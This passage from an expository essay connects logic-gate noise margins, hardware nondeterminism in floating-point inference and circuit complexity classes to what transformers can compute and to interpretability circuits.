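The gaps V_IL − V_OL and V_OH − V_IH are the noise margins. Suppose a gate must output at most 0.1 volts (V_OL) for a 0 and at least 0.9 volts (V_OH) for a 1, while the next gate accepts anything up to 0.4 volts (V_IL) as a 0 and anything from 0.6 volts (V_IH) as a 1. Both margins are then 0.3 volts. If noise raises a 0 from 0.1 to 0.35 volts, the next gate still reads it as a 0. If that gate is an inverter, it must output at least 0.9 volts, so the error does not carry over to the following stage.

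Restoring the signal requires amplification. As the inverter's input rises from 0.4 to 0.6 volts, its output must fall from at least 0.9 to at most 0.1 volts, an average gain of at least 4. Diodes and resistors can form AND and OR gates, but they cannot amplify, so the signal weakens at each stage and it is hard to chain many gates.

Activations in a neural network have no such rule. Suppose a chain of nine copies of the counting network for XOR, ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1), computes the parity of ten bits, with each copy combining the running result with the next bit. All ten bits should be 0, but each arrives as 0.05. The first copy outputs 0.10, the second 0.15 and the ninth 0.50, halfway between the two possible answers. Now suppose the chain uses threshold gates instead, with h₁ firing when a + b is at least ½ and h₂ when it is at least 1½. This chain computes the same function on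 bits, but every stage outputs exactly 0 for these inputs.

The computer that runs the ReLU network stores each activation as bits, and its gates restore each bit. This keeps an activation of 0.05 at 0.05 but doesn't move it towards 0.

Training can still produce parts that behave almost like switches. When one of an attention head's scores is far above the rest, the head puts nearly all its weight on that position, and small changes to the scores barely affect the weights. A designer can rely on a gate's truth table as long as the noise stays within the margins, but an analyst who wants to treat a neuron as a switch first has to show that the values between "on" and "off" do not matter.

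### The network's circuit and the chip that runs it

A trained network usually runs on a chip whose designers knew nothing about its weights. Most of a transformer's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and the same array of multipliers does this for every head and layer in turn, reading each one's weights from memory. An interpretability circuit therefore has no fixed physical location. Head 82 in the quote-closing circuit has a definite place in the network's graph, but there is no corresponding patch of silicon. (It would have one if someone built a chip with the weights wired in.)

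The type of hardware unit that performs a matrix multiplication can change between requests. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that a graphics processor divides the multiplication into tiles and assigns them to its cores. For large jobs, it uses tensor cores, which are special units that multiply whole tiles at once. When it handles only one request, the fastest programs usually do not use tensor cores.

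Jonas and Kording showed that looking for a program's behaviour in the hardware can be misleading. They disabled the transistors of the simulated 6502 one at a time and checked whether it could still start each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others were necessary for just one game, but they do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that any program might need. It would therefore be wrong to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

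Unlike damage to a chip, ablation in a neural network changes a number in the computation and leaves the hardware intact. A broken multiplier would corrupt whatever calculations passed through it rather than remove one attention head. The warning from the 6502 still applies in one respect, because a head that is necessary for one task may also do general work that other tasks need.

The neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis help distinguish the network from the chip, though the usual version leaves some ambiguity. Its three levels are the problem a system solves, the algorithm and representations it uses, and their implementation. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, put interpretability circuits at the implementation level, by which they mean artificial neurons and their connections. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020)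 allows an implementation to be either physical or in software. Under that definition, an attention head and the transistors that run it belong to the same level.

An earlier version is more useful here. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, distinguished four levels and separated mechanisms from the hardware that realises them. His example was the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies:

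| Level | Fourier transform | Quote-closing circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | The transform itself | Close a string with the kind of quote that opened it |
| Algorithm | The fast Fourier transform | Record the type of quote, find where it opened, copy the type to the last position |
| Mechanism | Adders, multipliers and digital memory | Two neurons, several channels and one attention head |
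| Hardware | Transistors and other basic components | Any chip that can run the network |

Marr's list of mechanisms includes memories "accessed by address or by content". An attention head is quite close to a memory accessed by content, since it finds a value by comparing a query with keys.

An interpretability circuit belongs to the two middle rows. The nodes and edges are the mechanism, and the analyst's account of what they do is the algorithm. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the boundary between the two. Still, finding the mechanism does not by itself reveal the algorithm. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a complete trace of a network's computation on one input formally proves what the network outputs for that input, but is usually a poor explanation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*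 (2024) similarly argues that, without some interpretation, one can say only that the embedding vectors are the representations and the forward pass (a single run of the network) is the algorithm.

Marr described the levels as "only loosely related". The same transform can run on digital adders or, with a different algorithm, on a laser and photographic plates. But he also thought the available hardware strongly influences which mechanisms and algorithms people use. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers are a recent example, because they run inefficiently on graphics processors.

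### When the order of additions matters

The hardware can also affect the output. Computers usually store activations as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits. Near 10^8, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so 10^8 + 1 rounds back to 10^8, and the order of operations changes the answer:

(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0

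(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

Logic synthesis can regroup a chain of XORs freely, because (a XOR b) XOR c always equals a XOR (b XOR c). Regrouping floating-point additions can change the result, because each addition rounds its answer. In one demonstration, Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The true sum was 0, but the program produced 102 different results, all tiny. The gates work correctly and a given order gives the same result every time, so the differences don't come from electrical noise.

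Such small differences can change what a language model writes. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. The temperature was 0, so the software always picked the most probable token, which should have made the answers identical. There were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City". Once two answers differ by a token, the model is continuing from different text, so further differences can follow.

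Thinking Machines rejects, for this case, the popular explanation that a processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive. A language model's forward pass normally contains no such additions, and when the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical to the last bit.

It identifies batch size as the cause. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is large, each core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the program may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial sums. This changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. As a result, one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server, even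 though no information passes between their requests.

Thinking Machines tested the explanation by rewriting the relevant operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size. All 1,000 answers were then the same. The new code was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a separate test on a smaller model, although the company had not put much effort into optimising it.

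The weights and the graph of heads and layers were the same in every run, so no interpretability circuit for this model could explain why eight answers contained "New York City". For most purposes this hardly matters, because it is enough for a circuit to explain why both continuations were likely. It matters more for a claim that two programs are exactly equivalent. A proof that treats activations as real numbers does not guarantee that the programs will choose the same token when the top two are nearly tied. To guarantee that, the proof must also cover the number format and the order of the additions.

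## Circuits in complexity theory

Complexity theorists study the minimum number of gates and layers a Boolean circuit needs to solve a problem. They assume the circuit carries exact bits, and ignore the voltages, delays and rounding that chip designers have to deal with.

### Size, depth and input length

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe a circuit by four measures. Size is the number of gates, and depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Fan-in is the largest number of inputs to any one gate, and the basis is the set of gate types allowed. The XOR formula (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) has size 4, depth 3 and fan-in 2 over the basis AND, OR and NOT. The version with threshold gates has size 3 and depth 2. (These figures leave out the inputs, which some authors count as gates.)

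Two circuits of the same size can differ greatly in depth. A chain of 1,023 XOR formulas computes the parity of 1,024 bits with 4,092 gates and depth 3,069. XORing the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on until one bit remains, takes the same number of gates but only depth 30.

A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so one built for 1,024 bits can't accept 1,025. An algorithm such as "count the ones and check whether the total is odd" works for any number of bits. To compare the two, theorists use a circuit family, a sequence C₁, C₂, C₃, … with one circuit for each input length n, and study how its size and depth grow with n. A family has polynomial size if its size grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³, and constant depth if the same limit on depth holds for every circuit in it.

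These terms describe how a family of circuits grows with input length, so they cannot classify a single circuit. Any circuit, however large and deep, belongs to some family of constant depth and polynomial size, such as the family that uses that circuit for its own input length and a circuit that always outputs 0 for every other length. A trained network with a maximum input length is also finite, so whether the 12 layers of GPT-2 small count as constant depth depends on which larger models one puts in the same family.

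### Four classes

A complexity class is a set of problems that families of a certain kind can solve. Four classes matter most here, and all of them require polynomial size:

| Class | Depth | Basis | Fan-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant | AND, OR, NOT | Unbounded |
| TC0 | Constant | AND, OR, NOT, majority | Unbounded |
| NC1 | At most a constant times log n | AND, OR, NOT | 2 |
| P/poly | No limit | AND, OR, NOT | 2 |

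The 0 or 1 in a class name is the exponent of log n in the bound on circuit depth. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Tell (2025) notes in *Algorithmic Approaches to Lower Bounds* that threshold gates with arbitrary weights define the same class, TC0, as majority gates do, if polynomial differences in size are ignored.

The classes form a chain:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ P/poly

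TC0 contains AC0 because it only adds a type of gate, the majority gate. NC1 contains TC0 because two-input gates can count the ones among n bits in logarithmic depth. A small circuit of constant depth turns three numbers into two with the same sum. Repeating this step reduces n numbers to two in a number of rounds proportional to log n, and one ordinary addition finishes the count. A circuit of logarithmic depth can therefore replace each majority gate, and because a TC0 circuit has only a constant number of layers, the total depth stays logarithmic. P/poly contains NC1 because it drops the limit on depth.

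The symbol ⊊ means that the first inclusion is strict, so TC0 contains problems that AC0 does not. Nobody has proved that either of the other two inclusions is strict, so constant-depth threshold circuits might solve everything that polynomial-size circuits of any depth can, although theorists strongly doubt it.

### Parity separates AC0 from TC0

Parity is in TC0 by a short construction. For each k from 1 to n, let T_k be a threshold gate that reads all n bits and outputs 1 when at least k of them are 1. The output gate outputs 1 when

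T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − T₄ + … ± T_n ≥ 1

If exactly s of the bits are 1, the gates T₁ to T_s output 1 and the rest output 0. The sum then has s nonzero terms, alternately +1 and −1, so it is 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. The circuit has n + 1 gates and depth 2 for every n. For n = 2, it is the threshold circuit for XOR, with h₁ = T₁ and h₂ = T₂.

Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity at constant depth and polynomial size. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser published a proof in 1984 using random restrictions. They fixed most of the input bits at random and left the others free. An AND gate with many inputs will then almost certainly receive a 0, and an OR gate with many inputs a 1, which makes their outputs constant. A small circuit of constant depth therefore becomes much simpler, but parity does not, because its output still flips whenever any free bit flips.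 Andrew Yao and Johan Håstad later showed that a circuit of depth d needs size exponential in n^(1/(d−1)) to compute the parity of n bits. Tell notes that this bound is right up to constants.

Majority is not in AC0 either. If it were, we could replace every threshold gate in the construction above with a small constant-depth circuit of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, and parity would be in AC0.

The statement that parity is not in AC0 concerns how circuit size grows with input length at constant depth, and the bound still permits quite small circuits at particular lengths. A circuit can compute the parity of 1,000 bits by splitting them into 100 blocks of ten, computing the parity of each block, and repeating this on the 100 results and then on the ten that remain. That takes 111 parities of ten bits. Each is an OR of 512 ANDs with ten NOTs, or 523 gates, so the whole circuit has 58,053 gates and depth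 9, which is feasible to build. The same design for a million bits needs blocks of 100, and each block needs 2^99 ANDs.

Parity's membership in TC0 means that some suitable circuit family exists. The theorem doesn't show whether a trained network that computes parity uses the construction above, a chain of XORs or something else, so interpretability researchers have to look inside the network. A lower bound, however, covers every circuit of the stated kind, including one that training produced and nobody understands. It can rule out some accounts of what a trained network does, but it can't identify the right one among the rest.

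### What a non-uniform family can contain

The definition of a family does not require its circuits to resemble each other, so a family can solve problems that no program can. If all computer programs are numbered, one such problem is to accept an input of length n exactly when program n eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this for every n. For any particular n, however, the answer is one fixed bit, so C_n can ignore its input and output that bit. These circuits have trivial size and depth, which puts the family in AC0, but no program can construct it.

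The missing requirement is uniformity, which means that one simple algorithm can produce the circuit for every length. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023) uses a strict version for TC0, in which an algorithm must decide how the gates connect in logarithmic time. The parity family is uniform, unlike the halting family, because one rule describes all of it: gate k reads every bit and has threshold k. P/poly does not require uniformity, so it contains undecidable problems and is strictly larger than P, the class of problems that ordinary programs solve in polynomial time. The chain above holds for the non-uniform classes, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that whether uniform TC0 equals P is still open.

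Advice is the information that a circuit family stores for each input length n. It can depend on n but not on the input. It need not encode an undecidable problem such as the halting problem. Suppose a randomised algorithm errs with probability below 2^(−n) on any given input. There are 2^n inputs of length n, so the probability that a random string causes an error on at least one of them is below 1. Some string must therefore work for all of them, and it can be built into C_n, which then needs no randomness.

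### Trained weights as advice

In *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow suggests that a neural network's weights, which it learns in a long training process before it sees the input, play the role of advice. He had regarded non-uniformity as mostly a technicality because it rarely seemed to help in practice. One use was hiding random bits in a circuit, but pseudorandom generators could probably do the same job. Fortnow takes TC0 as a rough model of neural networks and concludes from recent progress in AI that non-uniform circuits are far more powerful than he had expected.

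One reader questioned the assumption of constant depth because each new frontier model seemed to have more layers than the last. The reader added that, in the published data, layers grew roughly in line with parameters. If depth grows with n, which corresponds to the context window, TC0 is the wrong class, but the reader was less sure how parameters had scaled with the context window. Fortnow agreed that it is hard to match asymptotics with real systems. His impression was that networks had recently become shallower and wider because such networks train more efficiently in parallel, though "shallow" still meant hundreds of layers.

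The reply does not settle the matter, since a few models with hundreds of layers are consistent with almost any rate of growth in depth. Treating the weights as advice is also a problem. One set of weights has a fixed size and serves prompts of every length up to the model's limit, so a single program could include it, and it is not formally non-uniform. A non-uniform family would need a sequence of larger models, each with new weights, as the input grows. Fortnow does mention larger, retrained circuits, but the reader had questioned the depth of that same sequence. Training is also a computation, so weights can store answers that no program could find only if the training data contain them. They can, however, store results that would take very long to recompute.

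Another reader suggested that AI systems could so far solve only what humans could, and that their success may therefore show that when a TC0 circuit for a problem exists, an algorithm can find it or a good approximation. The premise is harder to defend after the mathematical results that AI companies announced in 2026, but the point about learning does not depend on it. This interpretation seems to explain the evidence at least as well as Fortnow's. A trained network's success at a task shows that a circuit for the task exists and that training can find it, but not that advice was essential.

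### Almost every function is hard

Circuits of moderate size can compute only a tiny fraction of all Boolean functions, regardless of where their weights come from. Shannon showed this for relay circuits in 1949, and the same argument works for circuits of gates.

Consider circuits with n inputs and s gates, each of which computes any of the 16 functions of two bits. To specify a gate, we choose its function and the source of each of its two inputs. There are at most n + s possible sources, so there are at most 16(n + s)² choices for each gate. The number of circuits is therefore at most

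(16(n + s)²)^s

and each circuit computes only one function. For n = 20, the number of functions, 2^(2^n), is 2^1,048,576, whereas the formula gives fewer than 2^412,000 circuits with 13,107 gates. Even if every one of these circuits computed a different function, they would cover less than one function in 2^636,000.

The figure 13,107 comes from setting s to 2^n/(4n). At that size, the number of circuits is below the square root of the number of functions for every n ≥ 5. The count includes the same circuit many times, once for each way of numbering its gates. Correcting for this raises the bound to about 2^n/n. Known constructions compute any function with roughly that many gates, so nearly all functions need close to the maximum number of gates that any function needs.

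The argument does not show that any particular function is hard. It also establishes little about the functions people care about, which are far from random. Parity, for example, needs only a few gates per input bit.

### What is proved about specific functions

The proved lower bounds for unrestricted circuits are very weak. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the record for a function in P as 3.5n − o(n) gates, where o(n) is a term that grows more slowly than n. The previous record was about 3.1n. Theorists would like to prove that some problem in NP needs more than polynomial size, which would separate P from NP, but 3.5n is far short of that.

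Until 2026, considering much harder problems barely improved the known lower bounds on circuit size. Nobody had a bound that grew faster than linearly in n even for E^NP, the class of problems solvable in time 2^(O(n)) by an algorithm that can get the answer to any NP question in one step. Then OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula has a satisfying assignment. The algorithm is fast enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard 3-SAT is. Chukhin and colleagues explain that, by known connections, it also implies that some problem in E^NP needs circuits of size proportional to n√(log n) at infinitely many input lengths. They treat the algorithm as established, but three of the field's leading researchers were still helping to organise an independent review when AFP interviewed them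 for The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

A stronger claim followed within weeks. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), researchers outside OpenAI noticed a new bound inside one of its papers on matrix multiplication. It concerns element distinctness, the problem of checking whether a list contains duplicates, which is easily in P. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* gives the bound as n(log n)^a for some positive constant a, and reports that nobody had fully verified it. Even if the proof is right, the bound is only slightly more than linear. (OpenAI and Anthropic also published proofs in November 2026 that two classes called VP and VNP differ, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports. Those classes concern circuits that add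 and multiply numbers, and the result does not by itself separate P from NP.)

Restricting the circuits makes progress easier, up to a point:

| Circuits | Hard problem | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Parity | Exponential in a power of n, at each fixed depth |
| AC0 with gates that count modulo a prime | Majority | Exponential in a power of n, at each fixed depth |
| AC0 with gates that count modulo any fixed number (ACC0) | Some problem in NEXP | More than polynomial size |
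| Threshold circuits of depth 2 | Some problem in E^NP | n^(2.5−ε) gates, for any ε > 0 |
| Threshold circuits of fixed depth d | Parity | n^(1+C^(−d)) wires, for some constant C > 1 |

NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time. It is much larger than P, but nobody has proved that it contains a problem outside non-uniform TC0. Tell points out that the question is open even for depth-2 threshold circuits. Such a circuit is a neural network with one hidden layer of threshold units, as *New algorithms and lower bounds for circuits with linear threshold gates* (2014) also notes. In *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) raised the exponent in the table's depth-2 entry from 2 to 2.5, after about a decade without progress.

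They used a method that Ryan Williams developed for the ACC0 result, which he explains informally in *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011). The method requires an algorithm that analyses circuits of some class slightly faster than trying all 2^n inputs, for example to decide whether any input makes the circuit output 1. If every problem in NEXP had small circuits of that class, a machine could guess a small circuit that encodes a very long solution and use the fast algorithm to check it. This would solve some problems faster than a known theorem allows, so at least one problem in NEXP has no such circuits. Nobody has found a fast enough algorithm for TC0.

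Another obstacle is that many natural proof strategies would also break cryptography that is believed to be secure. Suppose a proof identifies a property that most functions have, that is easy to test from a truth table, and that no function in TC0 has. The test would distinguish random functions from functions in TC0. But cryptographers have designed functions in TC0 that they believe no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. If they are right, no such proof exists, and a successful one has to use a property that is rare or hard to test. This would rule out the most obvious way to build on the counting argument, which is to look for properties that most functions share.

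NEXP is known to contain problems outside uniform TC0. An ordinary program can construct and run a uniform TC0 circuit family in polynomial time, and the time hierarchy theorem, proved in the 1960s, implies that some problems in NEXP require more than polynomial time. Nobody has yet ruled out that shallow threshold circuits could solve these problems if given the right advice for each input length.

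## What the TC0 bound says about transformers

A transformer has the same number of layers however long its prompt is, much as the circuits in a TC0 family have the same depth at every input length. Theorists have used this similarity to prove that, under certain conditions, every problem a transformer solves in a single forward pass is in TC0, however it was trained. An interpretability researcher could therefore reject some claimed mechanisms without looking inside the network, though most of the claims that researchers make fall outside those conditions.

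The earliest bounds were proved for simplified forms of attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer whose heads each attend only to the single highest-scoring position can solve only problems in AC0. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (*Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, 2021) let a head divide its attention equally among tied positions, which raised the bound to TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (*The Parallelism Tradeoff*, 2022) then proved the TC0 bound for any attention function, including the softmax weights that real models use.

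### Replacing a transformer with gates

Suppose a transformer has d layers and reads n tokens, and the vector h_i at each position i has c·log₂ n bits in total, for some constant c. The proof builds a threshold circuit that matches the transformer's output on every prompt of length n.

Most of this circuit consists of lookup tables. A function of c·log n bits has 2^(c·log n) = n^c possible inputs. Each input gets its own AND gate, which outputs 1 only for that input. Each output bit gets an OR gate, which combines the AND gates for the inputs where that bit should be 1. With NOT gates on the input bits, the table has depth 3 and at most n^c + c·log n + m gates, where m is the number of output bits. The same construction works for an exponential, a ReLU layer or any other function of that many bits.

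An attention head then takes four steps, and the circuit carries out each step for all positions at once:

1. For every pair of positions i and j, a table reads h_i and h_j and returns a score s_ij.
2. For every i, an adder computes the total Z_i = Σ_j s_ij.
3. For every pair, a table computes (s_ij / Z_i)·h_j.
4. For every i, an adder sums these over j.

One more table combines the heads' outputs with h_i. It covers the MLP, the normalisation and the addition to the residual stream. If an adder for n numbers has depth D, each layer has depth 9 + 2D. The token embeddings need a table of their own, so the whole circuit has depth

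3 + (9 + 2D)·d

For a 12-layer model, the depth is 111 + 24D. The formula does not include the prompt length n, so the depth is constant as long as D is constant.

We should not expect to find these tables in a trained model. GPT-2 small keeps 768 numbers at each position, which is 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number. Its longest prompt is 1,024 tokens, so log n is 10 and c is about 1,229. The table at the end of each layer would need at least 2^12,288 AND gates per position. That is still polynomial in n, because n^1,229 is a polynomial. Like any truth table, these tables would also list outputs without showing how the model computes them. Merrill and Sabharwal do suggest threshold circuits as a notation for mechanisms that researchers extract from transformers, but they add that "circuit" in interpretability is not exactly their formal sense, and they do not try to convert a real model.

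### Why averaging needs threshold gates

The tables use only AND, OR and NOT, so only the adders could need threshold gates. Suppose each position holds a 0 or a 1 and a head gives every position the same weight, 1/n. If s of the bits are 1, the head outputs s/n. A later unit that compares this with ½ computes majority, which is not in AC0. Therefore, no constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can simulate this head.

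Threshold gates can do it with an extension of the parity construction, which used one gate T_k for each possible count k. Take n whole numbers of c·log n bits each, and let x_ik be the bit of the i-th number with place value 2^k. For each t, let the gate T_t output 1 when

Σ_i Σ_k 2^k·x_ik ≥ t

The weights are at most n^c and the total is below n^(c+1), so polynomially many gates cover every possible t. For each t, an AND gate can detect whether the total is exactly t, which is when T_t outputs 1 and T_(t+1) outputs 0. OR gates then compute the total's binary digits. The circuit's depth is the same for every n.

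Floating-point numbers are harder to add because their exponents can differ enormously. In *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, Chiang (2024) groups numbers with similar exponents and adds each group exactly. The gaps between groups are so wide that only the two largest group totals can affect the rounded answer, and the second largest affects only which way to round.

This proof assumes that the computer adds all n numbers exactly and rounds once, but real graphics processors round partial sums. Chiang notes that different rounding rules can change what a transformer can compute, so he also proves a result about an ideal transformer, whose activations are real numbers and are never rounded. A TC0 circuit can approximate this transformer's output to within 2^(−n^k), for any fixed k. If the ideal transformer always decides by a larger margin than that, the problem it solves is in TC0.

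### Fixed depth, growing inputs and enough bits

TC0 is defined by families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length, so the theorem has to specify how the transformer changes as the prompt grows. In Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, the weights and number of layers stay fixed as the prompt length n increases, while each activation can use up to a constant times log n bits. One simple algorithm can produce the circuits for all lengths, so the result holds for uniform TC0.

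A prompt can supply a transformer with advice, though the fixed weights are not themselves advice. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal construct transformers that read a description of a constant-depth threshold circuit, followed by input bits, and evaluate the circuit on those bits. Given a suitable description for each input length, such a transformer can solve any problem in non-uniform TC0.

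Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that logarithmic precision models practical transformers better than constant precision does, even though actual models use number formats of fixed size. Under constant precision, the bound falls from TC0 to AC0, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero once n is large enough. They calculate that this happens at about 2,048 tokens for an 8-bit format, 2^26 (67 million) for the usual 16-bit format and 2^134 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a wider range. They base their conclusion on the two 16-bit limits, which are far above typical prompt lengths.

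Rounding can interfere with counting well before that. The usual 16-bit format has 11 significant binary digits. If a head outputs the fraction of 1s among 10,000 bits, then 5,000 ones give 0.5 and 5,001 give 0.5001, which also rounds to 0.5. Encoding 0 as −1 separates these two cases, but then 9,999 ones and 10,000 ones both round to 1. So an actual model falls between the two idealisations. Using more than log n bits doesn't change the bound. Chiang shows that a transformer stays within TC0 even with n^k bits per number.

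### Filler tokens, loops and chains of thought

The bound changes when the transformer gets more room or more time:

| How the transformer runs | Bits per number | What it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | Constant | Only problems in AC0 |
| One pass | About log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| One pass with filler tokens | Constant | Exactly AC0 |
| One pass with filler tokens | About log n | Exactly TC0 |
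| About (log n)^k loops with filler tokens | Constant | Exactly AC^k |
| About (log n)^k loops with filler tokens | About log n | Exactly TC^k |
| About log n generated tokens | About log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| About n generated tokens | About log n | All linear-time problems, and none that need more than quadratic time |
| Polynomially many generated tokens | About log n | Exactly P |

For k ≥ 1, AC^k and TC^k are like AC0 and TC0 but allow depth proportional to (log n)^k. The last two rows apply to heads that split their attention evenly among the top-scoring positions.

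The rows on filler tokens and loops come from *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026). Filler tokens are blank symbols added to the end of the prompt. An ordinary transformer compares n² pairs of positions in each head, whereas a TC0 circuit may have n³ gates or more. With polynomially many filler tokens, each gate can have its own position, which can attend to the positions that hold the gate's inputs. Svete and colleagues conjecture that without filler tokens no transformer of modest size can compute everything in TC0, but a proof would require progress on circuit lower bounds.

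They also find that added width cannot make up for constant precision. With filler tokens, a transformer of constant width and logarithmic precision can solve every problem in TC0. One with constant precision cannot solve problems outside AC0, even if its width grows polynomially, because it still cannot count.

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly. With about log n loops, it can solve every problem in AC1, which contains NC1, so the TC0 bound no longer applies even when depth grows this slowly. The same is true of a transformer with separate layers instead of loops, provided a simple algorithm can generate their weights.

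Chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate text before it answers, also adds depth. Each new token comes from another pass through all the layers, so Merrill and Sabharwal's proof no longer works once the model reads its own output. A chain of logarithmic length still leaves the model within TC0. If the model writes c·log n tokens from a vocabulary of v tokens, there are v^(c·log n) possible chains, which is polynomial in n. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing whether the model would have written each token at that point. If the model always picks its most probable token, exactly one chain passes every check, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. With polynomially many tokens, the number of possible chains is exponential, so this method fails.

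Most current language models write long chains of thought on hard problems, so the relevant complexity class for their final answers is closer to P than to TC0.

### Tracking five objects

To track five objects while someone rearranges them, a transformer has to read a sequence of permutations, each one of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, and give the final order. A person or a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) could do this by updating one arrangement at each step. The task is hard only for a computation of limited depth.

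A theorem of David Barrington makes the problem NC1-complete, meaning that constant-depth circuits can rewrite any problem in NC1 as a question about a sequence of permutations. The idea is to represent "true" by a permutation that moves all five objects around a cycle and "false" by leaving them alone. Suppose a sequence of moves A produces the cycle α if one formula is true and has no net effect if it is false, and suppose B does the same for a second formula with the cycle β. To compute the AND of the two formulas, perform A, then B, then A undone, then B undone. If either formula is false, everything cancels. If both are true, the result is α, β, α undone, β undone, which must itself be a cycle of all five objects. One choice that works is

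α: 1→2→3→4→5→1

β: 1→3→5→4→2→1

result: 1→3→2→5→4→1

Adding a fixed move at the end turns true into false, which gives NOT. Each level of ANDs multiplies the number of moves by four, so a formula of depth c·log n becomes a sequence of 4^(c·log n) = n^(2c) moves. The construction requires five objects because, with three or four, nesting it eventually gives a result that leaves everything in place.

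If a transformer of fixed depth could track five objects in one pass at every length, NC1 would therefore equal TC0. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, so they would reject the idea that a transformer can do this, but nobody has proved them right. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) lists other problems whose difficulty for transformers depends on similar unproved assumptions. Such a transformer cannot evaluate Boolean formulas unless TC0 equals NC1, and it cannot solve systems of linear equations unless TC0 equals P. Fewer problems are ruled out unconditionally. One is computing the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s, which is the number of ways to pick a single 1 from each row so that no two share a column.

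Now change the claim so that it covers sequences of exactly 32 moves. Permutations are associative, so the model can combine neighbouring moves in any grouping. Let P(t, r) be the combined effect of the last 2^r moves up to position t. Then

P(t, r) = P(t − 2^(r−1), r − 1) followed by P(t, r − 1)

Each round doubles the number of moves combined at a position, so after five rounds position 32 holds the effect of all 32 moves. An attention head can fetch the result for the earlier block, and an MLP can combine the two results with a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. If each layer performs one round, 12 layers are enough for 4,096 moves. The TC0 bound neither supports nor rules out this claim, whether or not TC0 equals NC1.

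The bound implies only that, if the two classes differ, every fixed transformer fails at some length. It doesn't give the length at which this method must fail. A wider layer could combine four blocks at once, using a table of 120^4 entries (about 207 million), and 12 such layers would handle almost 17 million moves. Most published interpretability circuits cover a limited set of prompts, such as the 15 sentence templates for indirect objects, so the bound doesn't apply to them. It can be used against a circuit only if the claim is that a fixed network gives exact answers at unlimited length in a single pass.

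### Shortcuts and the algorithms that training finds

With three objects there is a way to avoid the rounds. Every permutation of three objects is a rotation by k places, possibly followed by a flip, so two numbers describe it: k, which is 0, 1 or 2, and e, which is 1 if there is a flip and 0 otherwise. A flip reverses the direction of every later rotation. After n moves the overall flip E and rotation K are

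E = e₁ + … + e_n (mod 2)

K = Σ_i (−1)^(e₁ + … + e_(i−1))·k_i (mod 3)

A constant-depth threshold circuit can compute the parity of the flips before each position in parallel, use these parities to set the signs of the rotations, and add the signed rotations modulo 3.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) calls such methods shortcuts because they replace a long series of updates with a few parallel layers. To work out when the number of layers can stay constant as the input grows, it uses Krohn–Rhodes theory, which breaks an automaton into simpler ones that feed into each other. A proof in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) similarly stacks blocks of layers, one for each component, with an MLP between blocks that turns the results so far into the next component's inputs. In the example with three objects, parity is one component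 and the signed sum is the next.

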